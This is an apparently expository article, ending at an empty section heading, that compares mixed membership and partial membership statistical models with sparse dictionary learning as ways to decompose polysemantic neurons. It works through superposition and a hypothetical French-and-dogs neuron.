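# Mixed Membership Models and Sparse Dictionary Learning as Ways to Decompose Polysemantic Neurons

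## Polysemantic neurons, superposition and the idea of membership

A polysemantic neuron is a unit of an artificial neural network that responds to several unrelated properties of the network's input. Such neurons are common in image and language models, and they make it harder to understand a network by working out what each unit does. Mixed membership models and sparse dictionary learning offer two ways to decompose them. In a mixed membership model, which comes from statistics, one data point can belong partly to several groups. Sparse dictionary learning, the method interpretability researchers mostly use, rewrites a layer's output as a weighted sum of a few learned directions, usually with a small network called a sparse autoencoder. Hardly anyone has fitted mixed membership models to a network's neurons, so much of any comparison between the two methods rests on inference.

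### Neurons, activations and features

A neural network computes in layers. In a typical layer, each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation on that input. The activations of a layer of m neurons form a vector in m-dimensional space. Language models process text in short pieces called tokens, and each token has its own activation vector.

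A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "the text is French" or "the text mentions a dog". The definition is not fully settled. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considered three working definitions without committing firmly to any. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), uses a practical test, under which a feature is a geometric structure in the space of activations that predicts the presence of a concept and also has a causal bearing on it. If researchers turn a supposed French feature up and down and the model's handling of French stays the same, the structure only correlates with French and fails the causal part of the test.

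In the simplest case, one neuron represents one feature. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee et al., 2023) reports neurons close to this case in Pythia, a family of open language models. Some were active almost only on French text. Setting one of them to zero in the 70-million-parameter model raised the prediction error on French sequences by 8% on average and barely affected other text. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the rise was only 0.2%. The researchers did not claim that even these neurons had only one meaning, because the French neuron also fired on French names in other languages, and a second feature could be so rare that random samples of text would not reveal it.

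Most neurons respond to more than one concept. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises results from Dreyer and colleagues (2024), who found one neuron in an image classifier that responded to lipstick and wild boars, and another that responded to hedge mazes and toy-sized terriers. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if two distinct concepts each activate it strongly and changing those activations affects the model's behaviour on both.

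Looking only at a neuron's strongest responses can hide the fact that it responds to many unrelated things. Gurnee and colleagues describe an early neuron in the smallest Pythia model that fires on "prime factors", "International Coven" and a great many other unrelated word sequences. Over ten billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 examples were the same fragment of German words beginning "Schönhe", so anyone who looked only at those 20 would have labelled it a German-fragment neuron.

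*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many concepts a neuron mixes. It uses language-model agents to describe the texts that activate a neuron most, break the descriptions into single conditions and cluster those conditions by meaning. The average was about 4.5 to 5.5 concepts per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the layer, and 2.2 to 2.5 in two smaller models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. The fact that every average is above two is more informative than the exact figures, which deserve little trust because a different clustering step would change them and they leave out weaker responses.

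### The superposition hypothesis

One explanation for polysemantic neurons is that the network has more features to represent than it has neurons. The usual way to make this precise is an additive model of a layer, here with n features and m neurons:

h = Wf = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

The vector h holds the layer's m activations. The number fᵢ is the value of feature i on the current input, and is zero if the feature is absent. The vector wᵢ, column i of the matrix W, is that feature's direction, which lists how much one unit of the feature changes each neuron's activation. Each row of W lists how much each feature affects one neuron. A neuron is polysemantic if its row has several large entries, and follows a single feature if only one entry is large.

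The superposition hypothesis holds that the number of features, n, is larger than the number of dimensions, m, perhaps much larger. A space of m dimensions has room for at most m mutually perpendicular directions, so some feature directions must overlap. This overlap causes interference, in which the presence of one feature makes features with overlapping directions appear slightly present too. Elhage and colleagues argued that a network can tolerate this interference if features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs.

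"Toy Models of Superposition" tested the idea on networks small enough to inspect completely. Each artificial input was a list of feature values, each either zero or a random number between 0 and 1. The network compressed the list into fewer dimensions and then tried to rebuild it, using a ReLU at the end. With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the trained network represented the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. As the features became sparser, meaning more often zero, the trained networks represented more of them, with some overlap. Without the ReLU, the network stored only as many features as it had dimensions, however sparse the features were.

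*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), uses a still smaller case to show why both sparsity and the ReLU matter. Two on-or-off features share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. Applying a ReLU to h recovers the first feature, and applying it to −h recovers the second. This fails only when both features are on, because they cancel and h is zero. If each is on independently with probability p, that happens with probability p², or once in ten thousand inputs when p is 1%. The best linear readout, by contrast, explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

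These results show that superposition can happen, but it is harder to say whether it explains the neurons of large models. Elhage and colleagues were unsure how far their toy results would carry over. The compound-word neurons in Pythia offer some support. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that each fired on "social security" and on many other things. None identified the phrase reliably alone, but the sum of their activations separated it almost perfectly from the other word pairs tested, as we would expect if features share neurons. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

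### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

One reason for that caution is that a neuron can serve several features even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Some neurons must serve several features if features outnumber neurons, but finding such neurons doesn't show that features outnumber neurons.

Shi and colleagues give a simple example with two neurons and two features. The feature directions start on the axes, w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1), so each neuron carries one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The first neuron then outputs 0.71(f₁ − f₂) and the second 0.71(f₁ + f₂), so both respond to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, since their inner product is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, and anyone who knows the angle can rotate back and recover f₁ and f₂ exactly. The features do not overlap or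 interfere with each other, and the neurons look mixed only because of the choice of axes.

The example depends on a neuron whose output can go below zero, as the first neuron's does when only the second feature is present. If two directions have no negative entries, every term in their inner product is zero or positive, so they can be perpendicular only if no neuron has a nonzero entry in both. Rotation is therefore a weak explanation for mixed neurons just after a ReLU, at least where features only push activations up. It is a much better explanation for mixing in the residual stream, the running sum that passes between the layers of a language model, because nothing in the architecture singles out its axes.

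Training can also produce polysemantic neurons by accident. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) studied networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own. Random starting weights can push two features towards the same neuron, and some common training pressures then keep them there. A list of the unrelated things a neuron responds to therefore cannot establish superposition. It may not even be good evidence of a mechanism. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which the top-activating examples for random directions showed coherent patterns about as often as those for trained neurons.

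The choice of method depends on the cause of polysemanticity. If the features are merely rotated, m directions are enough to separate them, but superposition requires more than m.

### From one component to a membership vector

A polysemantic neuron can be described statistically, whatever the cause of its polysemanticity. Liu and colleagues describe the texts that strongly activate a neuron as a mixture of K components, each made up of texts that activate it for one particular reason. They do not fit a probability model to this mixture, but a standard one is available.

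An ordinary mixture model supposes that each data point arises in two steps. First pick one of K components, choosing component k with probability ρₖ. Then draw the data point x from that component's own distribution, pₖ. The overall density is

p(x) = ρ₁p₁(x) + ρ₂p₂(x) + … + ρ_K p_K(x)

with the ρₖ summing to one. The sum can give the impression that every data point is a blend. It is not: each point comes from exactly one component, and the sum appears only because nobody observed which. One can record the hidden choice as a list of K numbers, π₁ to π_K, with a single 1 for the chosen component and 0 everywhere else. This is hard membership.

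*Statistical Models for Partial Membership* (Heller, Williamson and Ghahramani, 2008) relaxes that list by letting each πₖ take any value from 0 to 1, while still requiring the values to sum to one. The list is then a membership vector, and membership is a matter of degree. Hard membership is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. *Mixed Membership sub-Gaussian Models* (Qing, 2026) calls a data point with such weights pure and any other data point mixed.

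Seri, Rocci and Murphy (2024) give an everyday example from football in *Partial membership models for soft clustering of multivariate football player performance data*. A playmaker does a striker's work when the team attacks and a midfielder's when it defends. If an ordinary mixture model fitted to players' statistics gives him a 50% probability of being a striker, the figure expresses uncertainty about whether he is wholly a striker or wholly a midfielder. A membership of one half, by contrast, means that he is half striker. Erosheva and Fienberg (2011) stress the same difference in their encyclopedia entry *Mixed Membership Models*, and Heller and colleagues tell the two apart by noting that more information can remove uncertainty but cannot change a membership. Ten more matches might reveal which position an unfamiliar player holds, but they would not turn a playmaker into a pure striker.

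The membership vector gives the shares but doesn't specify how they affect the data. In the mixed membership model, the playmaker is a striker in some of his statistics and a midfielder in others. In the partial membership model, he is somewhere between the two in all of them.

### A neuron for French and dogs

A hypothetical neuron illustrates the choice. Its activation is normally distributed with mean 4 on French text and mean 6 on text about dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both cases. Each text is a data point, French and dogs are the two components, and the activation is the only attribute measured.

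The ordinary mixture model works well as long as every text is one kind or the other. The halfway point, 5, lies two standard deviations from each mean, so only about 2% of texts of either kind fall on the wrong side of it. If the two kinds are equally common, a text with an activation of 4.5 is about 55 times as likely to be French as the other kind. At an activation of exactly 5, the two are equally likely. Under this model, that means only that the text's kind is uncertain, because the model doesn't allow a text to be half French.

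The set-up is idealised but plausible. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports hundreds of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that strongly encode the language of the text. It is also reasonable to describe such a neuron by a distribution for each kind of text. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) does this for languages, comparing the full range of a neuron's activations, whereas earlier work used only whether the neuron was on.

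The bell shapes also have empirical support. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) recorded activations in several language models on texts labelled by topic or sentiment. Within one label, a neuron's activations were roughly normal. In Llama-3.2-3B the average skewness was almost exactly zero, while the average kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution, ranged from about 3.2 to 4.0 across datasets, so the tails were somewhat heavy. The wide gap between 4 and 6 has weaker support. Neurons that responded strongly to a concept had distinct means with limited overlap, but for weakly responding neurons, and in early layers, the distributions largely overlapped.

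A French text about dogs is entirely in French and entirely about dogs, but the ordinary mixture model has to assign it to one component or the other, with a predicted activation for the neuron near 4 or near 6. Adding a third component for French dog texts would solve this, but with K features that can occur in any combination, the same approach could require as many as 2ᴷ components.

Haider and colleagues measured real neurons on news texts that carry one topic label each. For one neuron, though, the science and technology stories near the middle of its activation range were about chips and processors, while those near the upper edge also dealt with subscription plans and the stock exchange. These are only a few selected examples, but they suggest that the activation can shift when a text belongs to two topics. How far it should shift for the French text about dogs, and in which direction,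 depends on how the two memberships combine.

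## Mixed membership: each attribute draws its own component

In a mixed membership model, each attribute of a data point follows one component rather than a blend of several, and the membership vector gives the probability of following each. In population genetics, the most literal example, a person may have ancestors from several populations, but each short stretch of DNA came from only one of them. *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers* (2023) describes such a model, where a person's membership in a population is the proportion of the genome inherited from it. A person with half membership in each of two populations therefore inherited half of the genome from each, not a mixture of the two at every gene.

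### Four levels of assumption

In her 2002 doctoral thesis, Elena Erosheva gave the model a general form that covers surveys, genes and text, for which researchers had developed separate versions. *Bayesian Mixed Membership Models for Soft Clustering and Classification* (Erosheva and Fienberg, 2005) sorts the model's assumptions into four levels.

The first level, the population, has K components and J attributes. Component k has a probability distribution pₖⱼ for each attribute j. Within a component, the attributes are independent of each other.

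The second level is the single data point, with membership vector π = (π₁, …, π_K). The value of attribute j arises in two stages. A hidden draw zⱼ first picks a component, choosing component k with probability πₖ, and the value xⱼ then comes from that component's distribution. Averaging over the hidden draw gives

p(xⱼ | π) = π₁p₁ⱼ(xⱼ) + … + π_K p_Kⱼ(xⱼ)

Every attribute has its own draw, and the draws are independent once π is known. Statisticians call this local independence.

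The third level concerns the membership vectors, which are unobserved. A model can treat them as fixed unknowns, but most applications treat them as random draws from a distribution D. The usual choice for D is a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameters set the average membership vector and how much individual vectors vary around it.

The fourth level is the sampling scheme, which says how many distinct attributes there are and how many times each one is measured. These repeated measurements are called replications. If xⱼᵣ is replication r of attribute j, the probability of everything observed about one data point is

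p(x) = ∫ ∏ⱼ ∏ᵣ [π₁p₁ⱼ(xⱼᵣ) + … + π_K p_Kⱼ(xⱼᵣ)] dD(π)

The symbol ∏ means "multiply over", and the integral averages over the possible membership vectors. An ordinary mixture model with independent attributes, each measured once, has similar ingredients in a different order:

p(x) = ρ₁ ∏ⱼ p₁ⱼ(xⱼ) + … + ρ_K ∏ⱼ p_Kⱼ(xⱼ)

Here the sum over components is outside the product over attributes, because one draw determines the component for all the attributes. In the mixed membership model, the sum is inside the product because each attribute draws its own component.

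Drawing a component for each attribute gives different predictions from drawing one component per person. Suppose that members of one component say yes to each of two questions with probability 0.9, and members of the other with probability 0.1. Someone with half membership in each component says yes to each question with probability 0.5, and to both with probability 0.25. Someone who belongs wholly to one component, with even odds as to which, says yes to both with probability (0.81 + 0.01)/2, or 0.41. The second person's answers tend to agree because both come from the same component.

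### Survey answers, words and links

The grade of membership model, which Woodbury, Clive and Garson introduced in 1978 for medical diagnosis, has many attributes, each measured once. *Describing Disability Through Individual-Level Mixture Models for Multivariate Binary Data* (Erosheva, Fienberg and Joutard, 2007) applied it to a survey that recorded whether older Americans had a disability in each of 16 activities, from eating and bathing to managing money. Each component is a profile that gives the probability of a disability in each activity. If a respondent has memberships of 0.7 and 0.3 in two profiles, the chance of a disability in bathing is 0.7 times the first profile's probability plus 0.3 times the second's.

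Sixteen yes-or-no answers can form 65,536 patterns. In *Applying Bayesian Mixed Membership Models for Soft Clustering and Classification*, Erosheva and Fienberg report that only 3,152 of these patterns occurred in 21,574 records, and most of those were rare. With so few examples of each pattern, a model has to pool information across patterns, and one way to do so is to use a few shared profiles.

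Text usually needs the reverse arrangement, with a single attribute measured many times. *Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (Blei, Ng and Jordan, 2003) treats the word as the attribute and each word of a document as a replication. A component is a topic, meaning a probability distribution over the vocabulary. To generate a document, the model draws a membership vector from a Dirichlet distribution. For each word, it then draws a topic from that vector and a word from that topic. A simpler model would draw one topic for the whole document. Drawing a topic for each word lets a document have several topics and adds only one parameter.

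All the words in a document share the same K distributions, so the model ignores their order. Survey questions are not interchangeable, because each profile needs separate probabilities for bathing and for managing money. Survey models therefore tend to have many more parameters, as Gu, Erosheva and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dimension-Grouped Mixed Membership Models for Multivariate Categorical Data*. A layer of neurons resembles a survey in this respect, since each neuron has its own typical activation for French text.

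The two arrangements can be combined. Erosheva and Fienberg describe articles from a scientific journal by two attributes, words and references, each with many replications. In their eight-component model, one article on reward and punishment, which the journal had filed under evolution, had a membership of 0.999 in a single component. An immunology article had memberships of about 0.54 and 0.46 in two components. Under the mixed membership interpretation, just over half of its words and references came from one research area and nearly all the rest from the other.

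Networks need a larger change, because a link belongs to two data points at once. Airoldi, Blei and colleagues (2007), in *Mixed Membership Stochastic Blockmodels*, give every node p a membership vector πₚ over K groups. For each ordered pair of nodes, p and q, the model draws a group for p from πₚ and a group for q from π_q. If these are groups g and h, a link from p to q appears with probability B(g, h), an entry in a K-by-K table. Averaging over both draws gives

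P(link from p to q) = Σ_g Σ_h πₚ_g π_q_h B(g, h)

where πₚ_g is node p's membership in group g. The sum over components has become a double sum, with one draw for each side of the pair. A node can therefore play different roles towards different partners. Neurons could be the nodes of such a network, though the original applications were to people and proteins.

One of those applications used a classic study of 18 novice monks in a New England monastery, who had ranked each other on liking, esteem and other relations. The model found three groups, which largely matched the factions that the sociologist Samuel Sampson had identified by living there. Sampson had also noted three waverers who took no side. When Airoldi and colleagues merged the relations into a single network, the model did not show the divided loyalty of one waverer, Amand. It did when they analysed relations such as influence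 and praise separately. Merging several measurements can therefore hide a mixed membership, which is a concern for anyone looking for one in a single neuron's output.

### K components as Kᴶ classes

A mixed membership model can also be written as an ordinary mixture with many more components. Take two components and two attributes. Write a₁ and a₂ for the probabilities that the two components give to the observed value of the first attribute, and b₁ and b₂ for the second. For a data point with memberships π₁ and π₂, multiplying out the product gives

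(π₁a₁ + π₂a₂)(π₁b₁ + π₂b₂) = π₁²a₁b₁ + π₁π₂a₁b₂ + π₂π₁a₂b₁ + π₂²a₂b₂

Each term on the right corresponds to a class with hard membership. For instance, the second term corresponds to the class of data points whose first attribute comes from component 1 and whose second comes from component 2. Averaging over the membership vectors turns the products of memberships into fixed class sizes. If every split of membership between the two components is equally likely, the sizes are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3.

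Erosheva and colleagues prove that a mixed membership model with K components and J attributes is equivalent to an ordinary mixture with Kᴶ classes, which they call the latent class representation. This equivalence clears up an old disagreement between one statistician, who had described grade of membership as a new type of model, and another, who had suggested it was a special case of latent class models.

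The classes are tightly constrained. With three components and 16 questions there are 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, classes, but all of them reuse the same 48 probabilities. Their sizes also depend only on how often each component appears in the list of draws, so the class "component 1, then component 2" must be exactly as large as "component 2, then component 1".

The two descriptions give every possible data set the same probability, so no data can distinguish between them. A survey respondent's answers can't show whether the respondent has partial membership in three profiles or full membership in one of 43 million classes. There could still be evidence against both descriptions. If two classes that should be equal in size turned out to be very different, both the constraint and the mixed membership model would be wrong.

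The equivalence holds for any valid set of components and memberships, but it does not guarantee that only one set fits the data. To guarantee uniqueness, *Generalized Grade-of-Membership Estimation for High-dimensional Locally Dependent Data* (2024) makes extra assumptions, including that every component has at least one pure data point.

The hidden classes also help fit the model. An algorithm can estimate which component each attribute came from, use those estimates to update the memberships, and repeat. White and Murphy (2016), in *Exponential Family Mixed Membership Models for Soft Clustering of Multivariate Data*, derive a simple update of this kind. A data point's score for a component is a starting value plus the expected number of its attributes that came from that component. When the starting values are small, the estimated membership is roughly the share of attributes that came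 from the component. For example, if 12 of a respondent's 16 answers seem to come from one profile and four from another, the estimated memberships are about 0.75 and 0.25.

### Nine clusters from three components

The classes become visible when the attributes are continuous and the components are far apart. In *A Tale of Two (Types of) Memberships*, Gruhl and Erosheva simulated data with two normally distributed attributes and three components, whose means were (10, 25), (25, 40) and (40, 10). In the simplest version, the standard deviation was 2 for the first attribute and 3 for the second in every component. They drew 1,000 membership vectors from a Dirichlet distribution and generated one data point from each.

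The mixed membership model produced nine clusters, arranged in three columns of three, where an ordinary mixture would have produced three clusters. A data point might take its first value from component 1 and its second from component 3, which puts it near (10, 10), although no component has its mean there. Mixed data points landed either in the three original clusters or in six new ones at the other combinations of the same coordinates, rather than gathering in the space between the original clusters.

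The size of each cluster follows from the latent class representation. Gruhl and Erosheva varied the total of the three Dirichlet parameters, keeping them equal. A small total makes most membership vectors nearly pure, and a large one makes them nearly even. The formula for the class sizes gives these expected numbers of points out of 1,000:

| Total of the Dirichlet parameters | In each cluster at a component's own mean | In each of the six other clusters |
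|---|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 313 | 10 |
| 1 | 222 | 56 |
| 10 | 131 | 101 |

As memberships become more even, more points fall in the extra clusters. This matches the published scatterplots, where the nine clusters were slightly clearer at a total of 10 than at 1. At 0.1, most points lay near the components' own means, and the plot looked much like one from a partial membership model.

When Gruhl and Erosheva let the spread differ between components, the grid of clusters was only faintly visible at a total of 1. They concluded that, outside some special cases, a scatterplot may not show how membership works, and that the analyst also has to consider how the data came about.

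### Switching and blending

In *Modeling Student Strategy Usage with Mixed Membership Models*, Galyardt (2012) distinguishes two interpretations of mixed membership. In the switching interpretation, a data point moves between components from one attribute to the next. In the blending interpretation, it lies between components in every attribute.

Her example is children's arithmetic. To add 7 and 2, a child may remember the answer, count on from 7, or count all the way up from 1. The first method is fast, the second slower and the third very slow. In a 1987 study by Robert Siegler, 99% of children used more than one method. If a child remembers half of the answers and counts from 1 for the rest, some solution times are short and others very long under switching, whereas under blending every problem would take a middling time. With two problems and three methods, switching gives nine classes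 of solution times, the same grid as in Gruhl and Erosheva's simulation.

If we record only whether each answer is right, the two readings lead to the same predictions. Suppose that remembering gives the right answer 90% of the time and counting from 1 gives it 50% of the time. A child who switches evenly between them has a 70% chance of being right on any one problem, and so does a child with a single in-between method that works 70% of the time. A single probability describes a right-or-wrong answer, so averaging two such distributions always gives another of the same type. The same argument applies to attributes with more than two categories, and to a whole set of answers, because those answers are independent given the membership vector.

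Solution times do not average in this way. If each method's times follow a normal distribution, an even mixture of the times from two methods isn't normal. When the spreads are equal, the mixture has two peaks if the means are more than two standard deviations apart. If the means are closer, it has a single peak and can look like blending, but it is wider than either component.

Nor does it help to choose a different distribution D for the memberships. For one attribute measured once, the model's overall distribution is

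p(x) = E[π₁]p₁(x) + … + E[π_K]p_K(x)

where E[πₖ] is the average membership in component k. Changing D changes the weights on the component distributions but leaves those distributions where they are. No choice of D can create a new normal distribution centred halfway between two components.

The problem also arises with distributions other than the normal. White and Murphy used the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, to model the number of laps that runners completed in each hour of a 24-hour race. They note that an individual's distribution has the same form as the components, with averaged parameters, only when the data are categorical, and that otherwise individuals should be understood as switching between components. If a runner has equal memberships in a type that averages two laps an hour and one that averages ten, the model predicts a mix of slow and fast hours rather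 than a steady six laps an hour.

A model's name does not reliably show which reading applies. Qing calls his model for continuous data a mixed membership model, but its mixed data points lie between the components, as they would under blending. Heller and colleagues' partial membership model also blends, by building one distribution from all the components.

### The neuron on a French text about dogs

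The hypothetical neuron from the previous example has a mean activation of 4 on French text and 6 on text about dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A French text about dogs might have a membership of one half in each component. Under Erosheva's model, a hidden draw then picks French or dogs with equal probability, and the activation comes from that component's distribution.

The neuron therefore outputs about 4 or about 6. The average over many such texts is 5, but only about 6% of them produce activations within 0.25 of 5, while about 38% produce activations within 0.25 of 4 or 6. An output of 10, the sum of the two means, would almost never occur because it is eight standard deviations above the higher mean.

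Equal membership also makes the neuron's output more variable. The variance is 0.25 on pure French texts and on pure dog texts, but 1.25 on texts with equal memberships, because the choice of component adds variation. An experimenter could test this by plotting the neuron's activations on many French texts about dogs. Two peaks near 4 and 6 would fit the model, while one narrow peak near 5 would be strong evidence against it. This prediction follows from the model's definition and is not a published result.

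Even two peaks would not establish partial membership. With one activation per text, J is 1 and Kᴶ is K, so the mixed membership model makes the same predictions as an ordinary mixture with the same average weights. It takes several measurements of the same text to tell whether each text is half French and half about dogs, or whether half of the texts are wholly French and the other half wholly about dogs.

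The text's tokens can provide further measurements if they are treated as Blei and colleagues treat words. The neuron might output about 6 on tokens that refer to dogs and about 4 on the rest, and the membership in dogs would be the share of tokens at the higher level. Switching between components is fairly natural here, because a text moves between subjects. The fit is still loose, because a token's activation in most language models depends on the tokens before it, so neighbouring activations are unlikely to be independent given the membership vector.

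### What separate draws would mean for a layer

The other source is the rest of the layer, with each neuron as an attribute. Suppose a second neuron has a mean of 7 on French text and 2 on text about dogs. Purely French texts then cluster around (4, 7), and texts purely about dogs cluster around (6, 2). A text with equal memberships is equally likely to fall near (4, 7), (6, 2), (4, 2) or (6, 7). At (4, 2), the first neuron's activation is typical of French text and the second's is typical of text about dogs.

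In a layer of 100 neurons, a French text about dogs, with its membership split equally between the two, would put about 50 neurons at their French level and about 50 at their dog level. Another text with the same memberships would also put about 50 at their French level, but only about half of those would be the same neurons as before. This is a strong claim. Every neuron draws from the same membership vector, so the model cannot make one neuron consistently favour dogs and another favour French unless that difference is already in their component distributions.

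A trained network is unlikely to behave like this. A neuron's weights are fixed, so if it depends strongly on dogs and weakly on French, it should respond mainly to dogs in nearly every French text about them. Without added randomness, the network also produces the same activations each time it processes the same text. The hidden draws would therefore have to represent differences between texts that the membership vector omits, such as the breed of dog or the style of writing. These differences would probably affect many neurons together, which would violate local independence.

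Part of this can be checked, because the latent class representation requires some classes to be equally common. In the example with two neurons, these are the class at (4, 2), which takes French for the first neuron and dogs for the second, and the class at (6, 7), which does the reverse. If the first neuron nearly always followed French and the second nearly always followed dogs, most texts would fall near (4, 2) and almost none near (6, 7). The model would then be wrong for that layer, whatever distribution of memberships it used.

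Gu and colleagues relax the assumption of separate draws by sorting attributes into groups and making one draw per group. Their model becomes the usual mixed membership model when each attribute has its own group, and an ordinary mixture when all attributes are in one group. They developed it for categorical data and applied it to the disability survey and a personality test, but the idea could extend to neurons that tend to activate together. A layer of 1,000 neurons with two components has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ classes under separate draws, but only 1,024 if the neurons form ten groups. Each group would still draw only one component, either French or dogs.

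Another reason to doubt switching is that a neuron's activation depends on a weighted sum of many inputs. If some of those inputs carry information about French and others about dogs, both can affect the same activation. Gruhl and Erosheva had a similar problem in their study of basketball players, which used statistics averaged over a season. They decided against mixed membership for these data, partly because a player can switch styles from one action to the next, but a season's average combines all of those actions. Switching would have suited records of individual actions better.

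## Partial membership: one blended distribution

The partial membership model gives each data point a single distribution that blends all the components the point belongs to. A French text about dogs has one typical activation for each neuron, between the neuron's French level and its dog level. Heller and colleagues derived the model from an ordinary mixture by relaxing one restriction.

### From a choice to a blend

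In an ordinary mixture, the membership vector π has a single 1 and is 0 elsewhere. Given that vector, the density of a data point x is

p(x | π) = p₁(x)^π₁ × p₂(x)^π₂ × … × p_K(x)^π_K

Any positive number to the power 0 is 1, so every factor drops out except the chosen component's. For a purely French text, with π = (1, 0), the expression is p₁(x). So far, the expression only selects one component.

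Heller and colleagues then let the exponents be fractions that sum to one. The product still makes sense, but the total area under it is now less than one (unless the components are identical), so it is no longer a probability density. Dividing by that area, c, repairs this:

p(x | π) = (1/c) ∏ₖ pₖ(x)^πₖ

The value of c depends on the memberships as well as the components. For the neuron with means of 4 and 6 and a standard deviation of 0.5, c is about 0.135 when the memberships are equal.

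Computing a new c for every data point could be slow. It is easy if the components come from an exponential family, a class of distributions that includes the normal, the Poisson and the yes-or-no distribution. Each of these has the form

pₖ(x) = exp[s(x)·θₖ + h(x) + g(θₖ)]

Here s(x) is a summary of the data, and θₖ holds the component's natural parameters, which are its usual parameters rewritten so that they multiply that summary. The term h(x) is the same for every component, and g(θₖ) makes the total probability one. Raising each component to the power πₖ and multiplying gives

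∏ₖ pₖ(x)^πₖ = exp[s(x)·(Σₖ πₖθₖ) + h(x) + Σₖ πₖg(θₖ)]

The term h(x) appears once because the memberships sum to one. The last term doesn't involve x, so dividing by c only corrects the constant. The result is a distribution from the same family, and its natural parameters are the weighted average of the components' natural parameters. For example, blending normal distributions gives a normal distribution, and blending Poissons gives a Poisson.

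An average of natural parameters is usually not an average of the familiar ones. The natural parameter of a Poisson distribution is the logarithm of its rate. A runner with equal memberships in a type that averages two laps an hour and one that averages ten would therefore average √20, or about 4.5 laps, rather than six. For a normal distribution, the natural parameters are μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²), which leads to

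1/σ² = Σₖ πₖ/σₖ²  and  μ = σ² Σₖ πₖμₖ/σₖ²

The quantity 1/σ² is called the precision. Blending averages the precisions, and weights each component's mean by its precision as well as its membership.

### The neuron at equal memberships

When activations for French text and for text about dogs have the same variance, the precisions cancel out of the formula for the mean. If a text has a membership of one half in each, its activation is normally distributed around 5, with the original variance of 0.25. About 38% of such texts produce an activation between 4.75 and 5.25, compared with about 6% under mixed membership.

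The answer changes if one component is sharper. Suppose that the variance is 1 on French text and 4 on text about dogs. The precisions are 1 and 0.25, which average 0.625, so the blended variance is 1/0.625, or 1.6. The mean is

(½ × 1 × 4 + ½ × 0.25 × 6) / 0.625 = 4.4

French has more influence because probability falls faster with distance from its mean. A text would need a membership of 0.8 in dogs for its expected activation to reach 5. Inferring a text's membership from its activation therefore requires knowing how much the neuron's activation varies on each kind of text. Under mixed membership, equal memberships give a mean of 5 whatever the variances for dogs and French, though the variance of the resulting distribution here would be 3.5.

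### Arithmetic and geometric averages

Gruhl and Erosheva describe the difference between the models as a difference in the type of average they use. Mixed membership takes a weighted arithmetic mean of the component distributions for each attribute, while partial membership takes a weighted geometric mean and rescales it. The arithmetic mean is high wherever any component with a sizeable membership is high, so it can have two peaks. The geometric mean cannot be high where any such component is very low.

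*A Nonparametric Bayesian Approach to Modeling Overlapping Clusters* (Heller and Ghahramani, 2007) had already combined components by multiplying them. Each component is a soft constraint on where a data point can fall, and a data point in several components has to satisfy them all. The exponents are 0 or 1 but need not sum to one, so a film can belong fully to both horror and comedy. This suits the French text about dogs well, since it is wholly French and wholly about dogs. With equal variances, full membership in both components still puts the neuron's mean at 5, but halves its variance to 0.125.

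Heller (2007), in *Efficient Bayesian Methods for Clustering*, tested this version on 500 films, using the genres of 200 to predict those of the rest. On a measure that combines precision and recall, it beat a mixture model limited to one genre per film in nine of 11 genres, but scored lower on action and children's films.

Heller and Ghahramani also considered adding the components' means, which would put the neuron at 10. They objected that if two components were identical, a data point in both should look like any other member of either, whereas addition would double its mean. This is a good argument for overlapping groups, but it has less force if French and dogs are separate causes that each raise the neuron's activation, as in the additive model of a layer. In that case, we should expect the response to double.

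### When a component rules an outcome out

The two averages also differ for yes-or-no data. If the probability of yes is 0.9 under one component and 0.5 under the other, equal memberships give 0.70 with the arithmetic mean and 0.75 with the geometric mean. So the earlier result that such data cannot distinguish switching from blending holds only if blending means taking the arithmetic mean of the probabilities.

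The gap is small there, but it grows as a probability approaches 0 or 1. Gruhl and Erosheva examined a series of cases in which one component's probability of a yes falls towards zero while the other's stays at 0.8. At equal memberships, their formulas give:

| First component's probability | Mixed membership | Partial membership |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| 0.001 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
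| 0 | 0.40 | 0 |

In the last row, any membership in the first component, even 1%, makes the probability zero, because zero to any positive power is zero. Under mixed membership, the same 1% would lower the probability only from 0.8 to 0.792. If one component makes a yes impossible and the other makes it certain, the product is zero for both answers, so the blend is undefined. Gruhl and Erosheva concluded that partial membership may not suit all binary data.

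Fitted models seldom contain exact zeros, but very small values have a similar effect. Seri and colleagues fitted a Poisson version to the season totals of 200 footballers in Italy's Serie A. The striker-like component averages about 112 shots, and the goalkeeper-like one averages 0.01. Under the model's formula, a striker with 10% membership in the goalkeeper-like component has an expected total of 44 shots, whereas a weighted average of the two rates would give about 100.

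This is a serious problem for neurons because, after a ReLU, many of them output exactly zero on most inputs. Take a neuron that fires on English text about dogs and never on ordinary French text. Partial membership implies that it outputs zero on a French text about dogs, however much of the text concerns dogs. In an additive model, French contributes nothing to the activation, and the neuron can still fire. I know of no reason to expect that, in a trained network, a neuron's zero response to one component would prevent it from responding to another.

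### Whole activation vectors

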